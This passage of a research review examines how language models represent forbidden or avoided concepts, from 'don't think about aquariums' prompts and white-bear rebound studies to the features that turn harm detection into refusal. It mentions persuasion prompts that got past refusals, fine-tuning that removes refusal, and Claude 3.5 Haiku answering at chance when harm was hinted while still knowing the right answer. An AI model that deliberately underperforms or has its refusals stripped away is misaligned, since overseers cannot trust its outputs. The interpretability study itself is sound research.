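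The lens can also give wrong readings. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects separate commentaries that the study's team invited from outside experts. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating the study's core claims on an open Qwen model, but he expects the lens to produce many false positives.

The effect of wording also varies between models. In Claude, calling a concept irrelevant suppressed it much more than saying "don't think" about it, at least as measured by the lens. In the 14 open models, the "focus" and "ignore" prompts gave no more control over the concept vectors than "think" and "don't think".

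### An instruction as a tag on the text

Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism for this but calls it speculation. Some attention heads probably attend to the earlier text fairly indiscriminately and so carry a little of "aquariums" to every later token. That would explain why a small amount of the concept remains when the model is told not to think about it. The instruction would then change the amount by tagging part of the text as more or less worth attending to.

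The arithmetic of attention shows how such a tag would work. At each position, a head computes a query $q$, and compares it with a key $k_j$ from each earlier position $j$. The result sets how much of that position's content $c_j$ the head brings forward (leaving out a scaling factor):

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j\, c_j$$

A tag is a direction that is added to a key and raises or lowers the product $q \cdot k_j$. Suppose a head attends to 20 tokens, one of which is "aquariums", and all the products are zero. Each token then gets 5 per cent of the attention. A tag that raises the product for "aquariums" to 3 increases that token's share to 51 per cent, and one that lowers the product to −3 reduces the share to 0.3 per cent.

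In all three cases the head carries forward the same content $c_j$, and only the amount changes. The amount can't fall below zero, because $e$ raised to any power is positive. If this is how the instruction "don't think" works, it can remove a concept from the later tokens but can't replace it with its opposite. That fits the finding that almost no model pushes a concept below the baseline.

The idea also fits the fact that the gap appears in a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, which probably has no elaborate way of supervising its own processing. Lindsey suspects that the mechanism developed to handle requests to talk about a topic, and that requests to "think about" one use the same mechanism. The Gemma results offer some support. The concept was strongest after words such as "the" and "of", where it could have been the next word, and it appeared in the copy in more than a quarter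 of the "think" trials. Kowalski and colleagues explain a similar pattern differently, suggesting that punctuation and words like "the" carry little information of their own, which leaves room for other information.

A tag on the word "aquariums" can't be the whole explanation. In Opus 4.1, "If you think about aquariums, you will be punished" worked about as well as "don't think", even though the threat comes after the word and a transformer's activations at a token can't depend on later text. The tag would have to be on a later token, or the change would have to be in the queries. Lindsey's example avoids this problem by placing the tag on the tokens of the sentence the model is about to write. None of these studies has traced the attention heads involved, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

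### What a weak concept could mean

Every model tested in these studies activated a concept's features more strongly when told to think about the concept than when told to avoid it. An engineer who knew that a prompt contained one of these two instructions could often tell which from the strength of the activation. Without that knowledge, avoidance is much harder to recognise, because several other things also produce weak activation.

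Kowalski and colleagues asked models to think about a concept "at intensity 1 out of 4", then 2, 3 and 4, and in nearly all of them the concept's measured strength rose with the requested intensity. A faint concept could therefore be one the model was asked to think about faintly, or one that has nothing to do with the task. In 11 of the 13 open models, the Jacobian lens missed the concept in more than 90 per cent of "don't think" trials. If it also misses nearly every concept that nobody has mentioned, then failing to detect a concept multiplies the odds of "told to avoid it" over "never mentioned" by between 0.9 and 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

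In Claude, a forbidden concept is instead hard to distinguish from one that the prompt merely mentions. The lens shows both about equally often, so finding a concept doesn't suggest avoidance either. Calling the concept irrelevant weakens it more than any other instruction does, but treating a concept as irrelevant is different from trying to keep it out of the output.

Thinking about something is also a poor proxy for pursuing it. A company might tell its email assistant to think about data leaks so that it can stop them, and a saboteur might give the same instruction to an assistant meant to cause them. Both assistants should have a strong leak concept. Prompts that promise reward or punishment come a little closer to giving the model a goal, but the outcome still depends on whether the model thinks about something, not on whether it brings that thing about.

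A reader of Kowalski and colleagues' post suggested that the missing information might be elsewhere. To obey "don't think about bread", a model plausibly has to keep some record that bread is to be avoided, and a bread concept vector would miss this record if it points in a different direction. The researchers agreed that this was possible. One could test it by taking many different words, subtracting the activations when a word isn't mentioned from those when the model is told not to think about it, and checking whether the differences share a direction. If they do, that direction would be a better indicator of avoidance than the strength of the bread concept.

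## What happens when a word or an action is forbidden

A model that copies a fixed sentence can follow the instruction "don't think about aquariums" without having to suppress the word. Keeping track of the forbidden thing is more useful when the model writes its own text and has to leave something out. To describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, for example, it might have to recognise when "knife" would be the natural next word.

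The "white bear" effect comes from a 1987 study by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues, in which people told not to think of a white bear kept thinking of it. A common explanation is that people keep checking whether they are obeying, and the check brings the bear to mind.

A language model would show a true rebound if "do not mention white bears" made the concept stronger, or the word more likely, than a prompt that mentions white bears without forbidding them does.

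### Probing for a white bear

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm, fraud and privacy. They wrote 136 short requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and gave each one five endings:

| Condition | Ending |
|---|---|
| Absent | none |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Prohibited | "Do not mention white bear." |
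| Prohibited indirectly | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Something else prohibited | "Do not mention flowers." |

They then applied a linear probe for each concept at every layer. A probe needs a single activation, so they tried using the last token, the average over all tokens, and only the tokens that name the concept. The table gives the average probe scores at the layer where the prohibition raised the score most.

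| Positions read | Layer | Absent | Prohibited | Mentioned | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.72 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 | 2.11 |
| Tokens naming the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 2.66 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the average difference between "prohibited" and "absent" divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

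In all three rows the prohibited concept scores higher than the mentioned one, which looks like a rebound. But these are the layers most favourable to the prohibition, and the order reverses in most of the network. At layer 12, for instance, the tokens naming the concept scored 0.903 when the prompt asked for it, 0.830 when the prompt prohibited it and 0.140 when it was absent. Ramnauth and Scassellati summarise their results as

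$$f_c(h_{\text{mentioned}}) > f_c(h_{\text{prohibited}}) \gg f_c(h_{\text{absent}})$$

where $f_c$ is the probe's score for concept $c$. A true rebound would need the first two terms the other way round.

The large gap at the last token probably comes from the wording. The prohibition ends with "white bear", while the request to include it ends with "in the description". An activation in an early layer mostly reflects nearby words, so the probe can detect the concept more easily at the end of the prohibition. The last-token score for a prohibited concept peaked in layers 1 to 4 and then declined, while the score for a mentioned concept stayed high in the middle and later layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model briefly makes the concept more accessible while it processes the instruction, and then weakens it.

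### How much of this is the prompt

An average over all tokens includes the prompt, where the forbidden words stand. Because the probe is linear, its score before squeezing is just the average of what each position contributes:

$$w_c \cdot \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_c \cdot h_t$$

Suppose a text has ten tokens, "white" and "bear" contribute 10 each, and the other eight contribute nothing. The average is 2. If the probe's offset $b_c$ is −1, the score is $\sigma(2-1) = 0.73$, compared with $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ for a text without the two words. Those two words alone would make the probe classify the concept as present.

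The results suggest that something like this happened. Layer 0 is the model's input, before any attention head or MLP has run. At the tokens naming the concept, the probes' layer 0 score was already 0.802 for both the prohibition and the mention, compared with 0.219 when the concept was absent. The difference between prohibited and absent was therefore 0.583 at layer 0, and it was 0.588 at the last layer.

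Ramnauth and Scassellati included the indirect prohibition because they anticipated the objection. It never names the white bear, but it still raised the probe's score by up to 0.53, with similar increases in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They conclude that repeating the forbidden word can't be the whole explanation.

The control removes only the concept's name. Its prompt still describes a white bear as a large white mammal in the Arctic. In Mistral the difference was largest at layer 0, where the probe can respond only to separate words such as "mammal". A better control would add a prompt that asks the model to include the large white mammal, or would read only the reply's tokens. In all three models, the effect also dipped in the middle layers and rose again in the late ones. The leftover words explain this late rise less well than the rest of the effect, though the averages there still include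 the prompt.

### Attention and word choice

On average, a prohibition drew slightly less attention to the concept's words than a mention did, about 1.0 per cent of the total compared with 1.2 per cent. Ramnauth and Scassellati had expected it to draw more. A few heads in the middle layers did give the words more attention under the prohibition, including head 4 in layer 14, where the increase was 6.8 percentage points. In the base version of this model, attention also carries "not" to the end of a prompt at about layer 14, so the head could be part of how the model applies the prohibition.

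The head could also just be reacting to the words' position. The researchers compared the prohibition with one about something else, such as flowers, but they had only seven pairs of prompts, and the average attention did not differ significantly. The same head stood out again, by 5.3 points, but among about a thousand heads, some large differences are likely to arise by chance.

They also looked for traces of the forbidden concept in what the model wrote. Told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The researchers scored how similar each output was in meaning to the concept:

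| Condition | Similarity | Outputs naming the concept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0 |
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3 |
| Prohibited | 0.284 | 0 |
| Prohibited indirectly | 0.282 | 0 |
| Something else prohibited | 0.299 | 12.3 |

On matched prompts, the prohibition brought the text closer to the concept by 0.012, which is statistically significant but a tenth of the effect of a mention. Prohibiting something else brought the text even closer, so a model told not to mention flowers wrote text slightly closer to the concept of white bears than a model told not to mention white bears.

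The researchers removed outputs that named the forbidden concept before analysing the rest, so the zeros don't show that the model always obeyed. For the direct prohibition, 375 of the 408 outputs remain. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the model named it about 8 per cent of the time, not much less than the 10 per cent for prompts that never mentioned it. The removal also lowers the prohibition's similarity score, which may explain some of the gap with the flowers condition but can't explain why the prohibition scores above "absent".

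### A rebound that depends on the baseline

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that language models do rebound. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gave a topic, told the model not to mention a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers measured how likely the model was to write the forbidden word next:

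$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{filler of length } \ell) - \text{average of } \log_2 p(\text{word}) \text{ for the longest fillers}$$

A value of 3 bits means the word is about eight times as likely as after the longest fillers. The researchers count any positive value as a rebound. Rebounds were strongest with filler related to the topic, weaker with grammatical but nearly empty filler, and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or no rebound.

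But both terms come from prompts with the same prohibition. Language models tend to repeat recent words, so "sheep" may be more likely just after "do not mention sheep" than a thousand tokens later, regardless of how the model handles the "not". Related filler can also raise the word's probability. One prompt follows the prohibition on sheep with a sentence about cows and pigs, which would make "sheep" more likely even without the prohibition. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares prompts with and without the prohibition, but their rebound curves use the first measure. The curves therefore show that the forbidden word's probability depends on what follows the prohibition, but not that the prohibition raised it.

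Their experiment on attention heads is more informative because it intervenes on the model, switching off the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27 per cent of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, about 30 per cent made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. The strongest suppressors were mostly in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17.

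This resembles the behaviour of the shortcut heads around layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, which favour "frog" whether or not the prompt says "not an amphibian". The amplifiers may be copying a word from the prompt regardless of the prohibition. Switching them off in prompts that mention the word without forbidding it would show whether their role is specific to prohibitions.

### When the forbidden word comes out anyway

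*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) has a better baseline because it compares each prompt with the same prompt without the prohibition. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 sentences, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is ____", with one word each, and instructed it not to use the obvious answer. Rana calls the obvious answer's probability $P_0$ without the prohibition and $P_1$ with it.

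The more natural the word, the more often the model produced it anyway:

| $P_0$ | Samples with the forbidden word (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 43.9 |

A prohibition backfires in a practical sense if it makes the word more likely, so that $P_1$ is greater than $P_0$. This happened in 27 per cent of the prompts where the model failed and 13 per cent of those where it succeeded, or about 16 per cent of all prompts. In 40 per cent of the failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third of failures, the probability changed little. Where the prohibition backfired, merely mentioning the word might have been the cause, since the prompt without the prohibition doesn't contain it.

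Rana then looked for the layers responsible. Each layer's attention and MLP add something to the word's final score, so one can read off which parts push for the word and which push against it. Failures and successes diverged in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the network. For the most natural words, the contributions at layer 27 were:

| Outcome | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 |
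| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |

The last MLP promotes the forbidden word even when the model obeys the instruction not to write it. If the MLP promotes "Jupiter", that doesn't mean the model is about to write it.

Patching supports the importance of the late layers. Rana took the residual stream at the final position from the run without the prohibition and patched it into the run with the prohibition. Up to layer 17, this made almost no difference. In successes, patching layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, so by then the activation at that position carried much of the prohibition's effect. In failures, patching layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the prohibition had increased the forbidden word's presence in the residual stream. The patched failures were spread about evenly across all levels of $P_0$, which gives extra weight to unlikely words. An unlikely word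 comes out only if something raises its probability, so part of this effect follows from how failures are defined.

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but also in 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. The study's first version, from January 2026, classified failures without checking successes. Rana added the check in a corrected version in November. Heads that attend to a forbidden word, like the ones in Llama, need the same check before they can be treated as a sign of obedience or disobedience.

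### Counting "disagree" as a yes

For forbidden actions, two audits by the same researchers seem to show models ignoring the "not" in moral questions. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 dilemmas in four wordings each and asked whether they agreed with a proposal about what to do. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford his daughter's operation could easily rob a store. They report that eight small open models endorsed the action at a rate of 0.80 when the proposal said that people should not do it, and at 0.97 in a more complicated negated wording.

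These rates come from a scoring rule that counts "disagree" as an endorsement whenever the proposal is negated. Undoing the rule gives the models' actual answers, averaged over all the dilemmas:

| Wording, in the robbery dilemma | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store. | 29 | 71 | 0.29 |
| They should not rob the store. | 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | 46 | 54 | 0.46 |
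| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | 3 | 97 | 0.97 |

The small models mostly disagreed with both the affirmative proposal and the one containing "not", at rates of about 71 and 80 per cent. These rates are fairly close, which could mean that the models ignored the "not". But a habit of answering "disagree" to any troubling proposal would produce much the same figures. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the models mostly disagreed even with the affirmative version.

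The 0.97 is even weaker evidence. Models that ignored the "not" in the last proposal should have answered it roughly as they answered the third, where 54 per cent of answers were "disagree". The wording also changes from "even if" to "if", which muddies the comparison, but the jump to 97 per cent suggests that the models responded to some difference between the proposals. Rejecting the idea that parents should not save their daughter is also natural, and it hardly amounts to approving of robbery.

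*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), the pair's related audit of 16 models, confirms much of this. Two people read 198 of the responses. Of the 102 that the rule had counted as endorsements, 39 turned out not to be, and 25 of those argued against the action. The audit also introduces a better measure. If $p_0$ is the rate of agreement with "should" and $p_1$ the rate of agreement with "should not", a coherent model has

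$$p_0 + p_1 - 1 = 0$$

The four small open models in this audit scored −0.54, because they rarely agreed with either version. American commercial models scored −0.08 and Chinese ones +0.16. So the small models' answers are incoherent, even though 0.80 and 0.97 are bad estimates of how often they favour the action.

The results for one military dilemma seem to go against the claim that models ignore "not". Elkins and Chun scored the small models as endorsing firing on a building 100 per cent of the time under both "should" and "should not", and they describe this as ignoring the negation. Under their scoring rule, however, it means that the models always agreed with "should fire" and always disagreed with "should not fire". Those answers are consistent, though the opinion is alarming. Elkins and Chun also point out that they tested judgements about what other people should do, not obedience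 to instructions, so the audits can't show whether a model would ignore a prohibition addressed to it.

### Residue, monitoring or failure

A forbidden concept might stay active for at least three reasons. It might be residue, meaning that the prompt contained the word and attention carried some of it forward. The model might be monitoring its own output, and need the concept in order to recognise what to leave out. Or the model might be failing to apply the prohibition, so that the concept is on its way to being written. The three make different predictions:

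| Explanation | Where the concept should be strongest | Effect of removing it from the reply's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | at the prompt's words and soon after, even without a prohibition | little change |
| Monitoring | in the reply, wherever the forbidden word would fit | more violations |
| Failure | in the late layers, just before a violation | fewer violations |

More than one of these can be true of the same text. Residue fits most of the probe results from Llama, and also an older finding about steering. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) took the activations on prompts with an instruction that a certain word must not appear, and subtracted the activations on the same prompts without the instruction. The researchers expected the resulting direction to discourage the word, but adding it made the word more likely, because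 the subtraction had kept the mention of the word along with the prohibition. Subtracting the direction for "include this word" from the residual stream did work.

Ruling out residue requires a model that avoids a word nobody has given it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which a player describes a secret word without saying it. The secret word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompts, so the models had to work it out from the hints they learned to give. In one example, while the model was writing hints, the logit lens still showed the word "smile" clearly in layers 30 to 37. Across the 20 models, the secret was among the lens's top five candidates for at least one of ten prompts in 75 per cent of cases, and among the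 top five SAE features in 55 per cent.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found the secret even earlier. It examined 21 models of this kind at two formatting tokens that come before each of the model's turns and never contain the word. It looked for groups of activations that appeared only after the training. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one group had the secret word among its top four candidates.

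So a word that a model must not say can be active without being left over from the prompt. This doesn't prove that the model is monitoring for the word, because the secret word is also the subject of its hints. A model has to represent "smile" to write good hints about smiling, whether or not it may say the word. A cleaner test would train a model to avoid a word unrelated to its task, such as "smile" in a model that writes recipes, and check whether the word is active in sentences where it would fit.

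Some evidence also suggests that models can avoid a word without continuing to represent it. Yoon and colleagues contrast the weaker recall of "Madrid" in their models with accounts of human negation, in which people use the original answer to help determine what to exclude. However, their questions never name the forbidden answer, and a model may be unable to avoid representing an answer that the prompt names.

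In the game itself, naming the forbidden words helps a great deal. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had Gemma-3-4B describe the words on 194 Italian Taboo cards, each with a list of forbidden words:

| Condition | Descriptions that followed the rules (%) |
|---|---|
| No mention of the forbidden words | 34.0 |
| Forbidden words listed in the prompt | 91.2 |
| Not listed, but steered away from their SAE features | 55.7 |

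If rebounds were common in free writing, listing the words should have made things worse. Steering against the concepts was less effective than telling the model what to avoid, as one would expect if the model uses its knowledge of the forbidden words to work around them. But Candussio and colleagues chose only one feature per word, the one most active on it, and such features often have little influence on the output. Letting another model, gpt-oss-20b, reason before answering raised the share from 72.2 to 97.4 per cent. Reasoning could let a model check a draft against the list, though the figures don't show that it did.

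Failure has the most direct support, from Rana's patching, but only for cases where the model writes the forbidden word. The experiment in the table's last column would decide the more common case, where the model obeys but the concept is still active. However, removing the white bear direction may also remove the model's ability to write "bear", so a fall in violations would be ambiguous. A rise would be much harder to explain without monitoring, particularly if the model began to break the rule in ways that don't need the word, such as describing the bear.

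## How detecting harm becomes refusing it

Chat models refuse some requests even when nothing in the prompt forbids them. If a user asks how to build a bomb, the model usually gives a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", because its developers trained it to. Refusal is avoidance by the system itself, and researchers have studied it inside language models more closely than any other kind of avoidance. It is therefore the best place to look for the step at which a detected concept starts to steer the output.

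The chain from detecting harm to refusing it has at least three parts: features that detect something harmful in the request, later features that drive the refusal, and the words of the reply. Something in this chain should play the role that the sign of the readout weight plays in the toy system.

### A game in which the sign is visible

An older and much simpler network shows what we would ideally like to see. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for collecting the coin. The network takes in one small image of the screen and computes a probability for each move and an estimated value, which is roughly its chance of finishing the level.

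One of the middle layers has features that detect coins, saws and enemies. To find out how each affects the estimated value, the researchers computed its attribution. If $a$ is the layer's activation and $F(a)$ is the value that the rest of the network computes from it, the attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In effect, one turns the activations up from zero to their actual strengths and records how much each adds to the estimate, or takes away from it, along the way. The activations in this layer can't be negative, as in an ordinary SAE, but the attributions can.

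Coins usually had positive attributions, while saws and enemies had negative ones. The network's mistakes followed the same pattern. When it mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, its estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent, and when it mistook its own crouching character for a saw, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent. The researchers also blocked the saw feature from reaching the network's later layers. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. If the network had been seeking out saws, it would presumably have hit fewer of them after this edit.

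Even here, the signs can mislead. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, and that a coin and a long wall always appear there together. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total, but the second makes the wall look like something bad. The positive sign for coins is also weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. Since coins appear only at the end of a level, a network that had only learned to run to the right could also raise its estimate when it sees one.

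Unlike an estimated value, a language model's token scores don't measure how good or bad a situation is. Researchers have therefore had to tell pursuit from avoidance by looking at how a feature affects the scores of particular words, such as the "I" that begins many refusals.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Earlier work found a single direction in the residual stream that strongly affects whether a chat model refuses, and people often assumed that this "refusal direction" represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested this assumption on Llama and Qwen chat models.

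A chat model's prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn. The researchers read activations at the last token of the request itself and at the last formatting token, just before the reply. At both places, harmful requests that the model refuses form one cluster and harmless requests that it accepts form another. But these clusters could reflect either harmfulness or refusal, since the two normally go together. So the researchers looked at the cases where the model got it wrong:

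| Request | Model's response | Cluster at the end of the request | Cluster just before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | accepts | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless | refuses | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

The activation at the end of the request depends on whether the request is harmful, but a few tokens later it depends mostly on whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues looked at the harmful requests that models accepted and the harmless ones they refused. Of the positions they checked, only the last token of the request separated these mistakes by harmfulness in every model. An engineer who reads activations just before the reply, as is usual, would therefore mostly be measuring refusal.

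The last column has another possible explanation, which the researchers point out themselves. The model's assessment of the request might have changed by the end of the prompt, so that both clusters reflect harmfulness and the later reading is simply wrong. To test this, they followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The right answer to a harmless request is now a word that sounds like a refusal. They then steered the model along each direction:

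| Request | Answer without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Steered towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb request is the more informative of the two. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely, but the model switched to "No". The direction therefore seems to promote refusal words regardless of the question. For the cake, the model could have answered "No" because its assessment of harm stayed the same or because the direction pushed that word. This test therefore can't quite establish that refusal steering leaves the assessment unchanged. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, so they are nearly at right angles.

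Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, without the extra question, also made the models refuse it, as expected if harmfulness comes before refusal in the chain.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models that had been further trained to accept harmful instructions. The training changed the models' behaviour but barely changed the harmfulness reading. This is about as close as published work on refusal comes to the two email assistants, since the network represents a request as harmful both before and after the extra training but refuses it only before. The cases differ, though, because a model that accepts any harmful request may be indifferent to harm, like the toy system with a readout weight of zero, rather than trying to cause it.

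For the same reason, the harmfulness reading can be used to detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. On requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, a classifier based on this reading was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen requests. An engineer can use the classifier to detect a harmful request, but not to predict how the model will respond.

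Training can apparently strengthen the connection as well as weaken it. *HARC* (2026) also found separable harmfulness and refusal directions, and fine-tuned models to couple them. Some of the detection seems to come before a model learns to refuse. An exploratory online post about an open model, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, took harmfulness directions from snapshots made late in the initial training on text. These directions steered the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from later training stages steered it much more effectively.

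### From harm features to refusal features

SAEs can break down the coarse directions found by averaging. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for features that influence refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using seven categories of harmful request. They found 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama that mattered in all seven categories, and called these refusal features. They treated features that mattered only in some categories as harm features, reasoning that a feature for drugs or violence should matter mainly for requests about that topic. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

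To test whether one group drives the other, Yeo and colleagues turned the harm features down and measured the refusal features at the formatting tokens, where they are strongest. With $A$ for the strength of the refusal features, the suppression rate is

$$\frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

| Model | Features turned down | Suppression of refusal features | Fall in the probability of "I" |
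|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama | random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Each random set had a hundred times as many features as the harm set, so the number of features changed doesn't explain the difference. But the intervention was stronger than removing the harm features, so the results show that these features influence refusal, but not how much of a normal refusal depends on them.

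Another test supports the order of the chain. When the researchers changed the harm features but held the refusal features at their original strengths, Llama mostly kept refusing. The harm features therefore seem to act mainly through the refusal features in Llama, though in Gemma they probably also have some effect of their own.

A harm feature can start this chain even when the request is harmless. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) found in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* that, for a prompt about hugging, a feature for sexual content had the most influence on refusal.

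The labels of refusal features are a poor guide to what the features do. Yeo and colleagues describe some features shared across categories in Llama as relating to concepts such as "compliance, approval", but these features help produce refusals. An engineer who saw an "approval" feature active would probably expect the model to comply.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (AAAI, 2026), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale. They searched the same two models for features that help sustain refusal on 861 harmful prompts, and found 110 in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. According to Neuronpedia's labels, some of these features concern harm and violence, but most concern programming or punctuation.

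The researchers suggest that the texts used to label the features may have been unsuitable, or that the features encode general grammatical structure. The texts may have been unsuitable because refusal features are strongest at a chat's formatting tokens, and their closest equivalent in ordinary web text may well be a bracket or a line of code. A feature that helps produce a refusal in a chat could therefore get a label about punctuation.

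Many of the features (77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma) were also inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Turning off a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, but when the researchers left the inactive features out of the intervention, the models went back to refusing many of the prompts. At least some of these features must therefore have become active when others were turned off. Others may have had no effect, because the search accepted features in groups of five. A list of active features would have missed the ones that served as backups.

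### Features that read the input and features that push the output

A feature for harmful requests and a feature for refusing them have different jobs, and one can measure the difference without knowing what either is about. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score comes from amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and seeing how the highest-ranked of the 20 does:

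$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

A feature in layer 8 of one Gemma-2 model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no obvious effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

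Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both scores were low.

Neither score would necessarily identify a harm feature that leads to refusal. Such a feature makes words like "I" and "sorry" more likely several layers later, and these words aren't about harm. The output score tests only whether a feature promotes the words most closely associated with it, so a harm feature could score near zero and still determine the reply. A high output score doesn't show pursuit either, since a feature that makes the model write about leaks might be producing a warning.

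The distinction helps with choosing features to steer. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 reached 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 at layer 31. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, unselected features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection raised the scores by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to scores from an earlier study.

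When a label describes the inputs that activate a feature, a feature with a better label isn't necessarily more useful for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs of five types on three language models. They measured interpretability by how well a written description of a feature predicted which texts would activate it, and utility by the AxBench steering score. They compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's $\tau$, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steers better minus the share in which it steers worse. $\tau$ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs.

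Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. These steered about 52 per cent better on average than features chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score, and among them interpretability was no longer associated with steering performance. Wang and colleagues compared whole SAEs, so their result can't show whether the best-labelled features within a single SAE steer better or worse than the rest. All the SAEs came from middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found few features that clearly do either job. Still, the result gives an engineer little reason to expect a clearly labelled feature to have a clear effect.

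### A negative weight in Claude 3.5 Haiku

None of this yet shows where in the network detecting harm becomes refusing it. The closest evidence is preliminary work by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *Circuits Updates*, which Anthropic compares to results shared at a lab meeting. They gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

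The model still represented which answer was correct. A "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases. But the attention heads that normally carry the right option forward no longer attended to it reliably. One can split the query-key product behind a head's attention into contributions from pairs of features:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, w_{ij}$$

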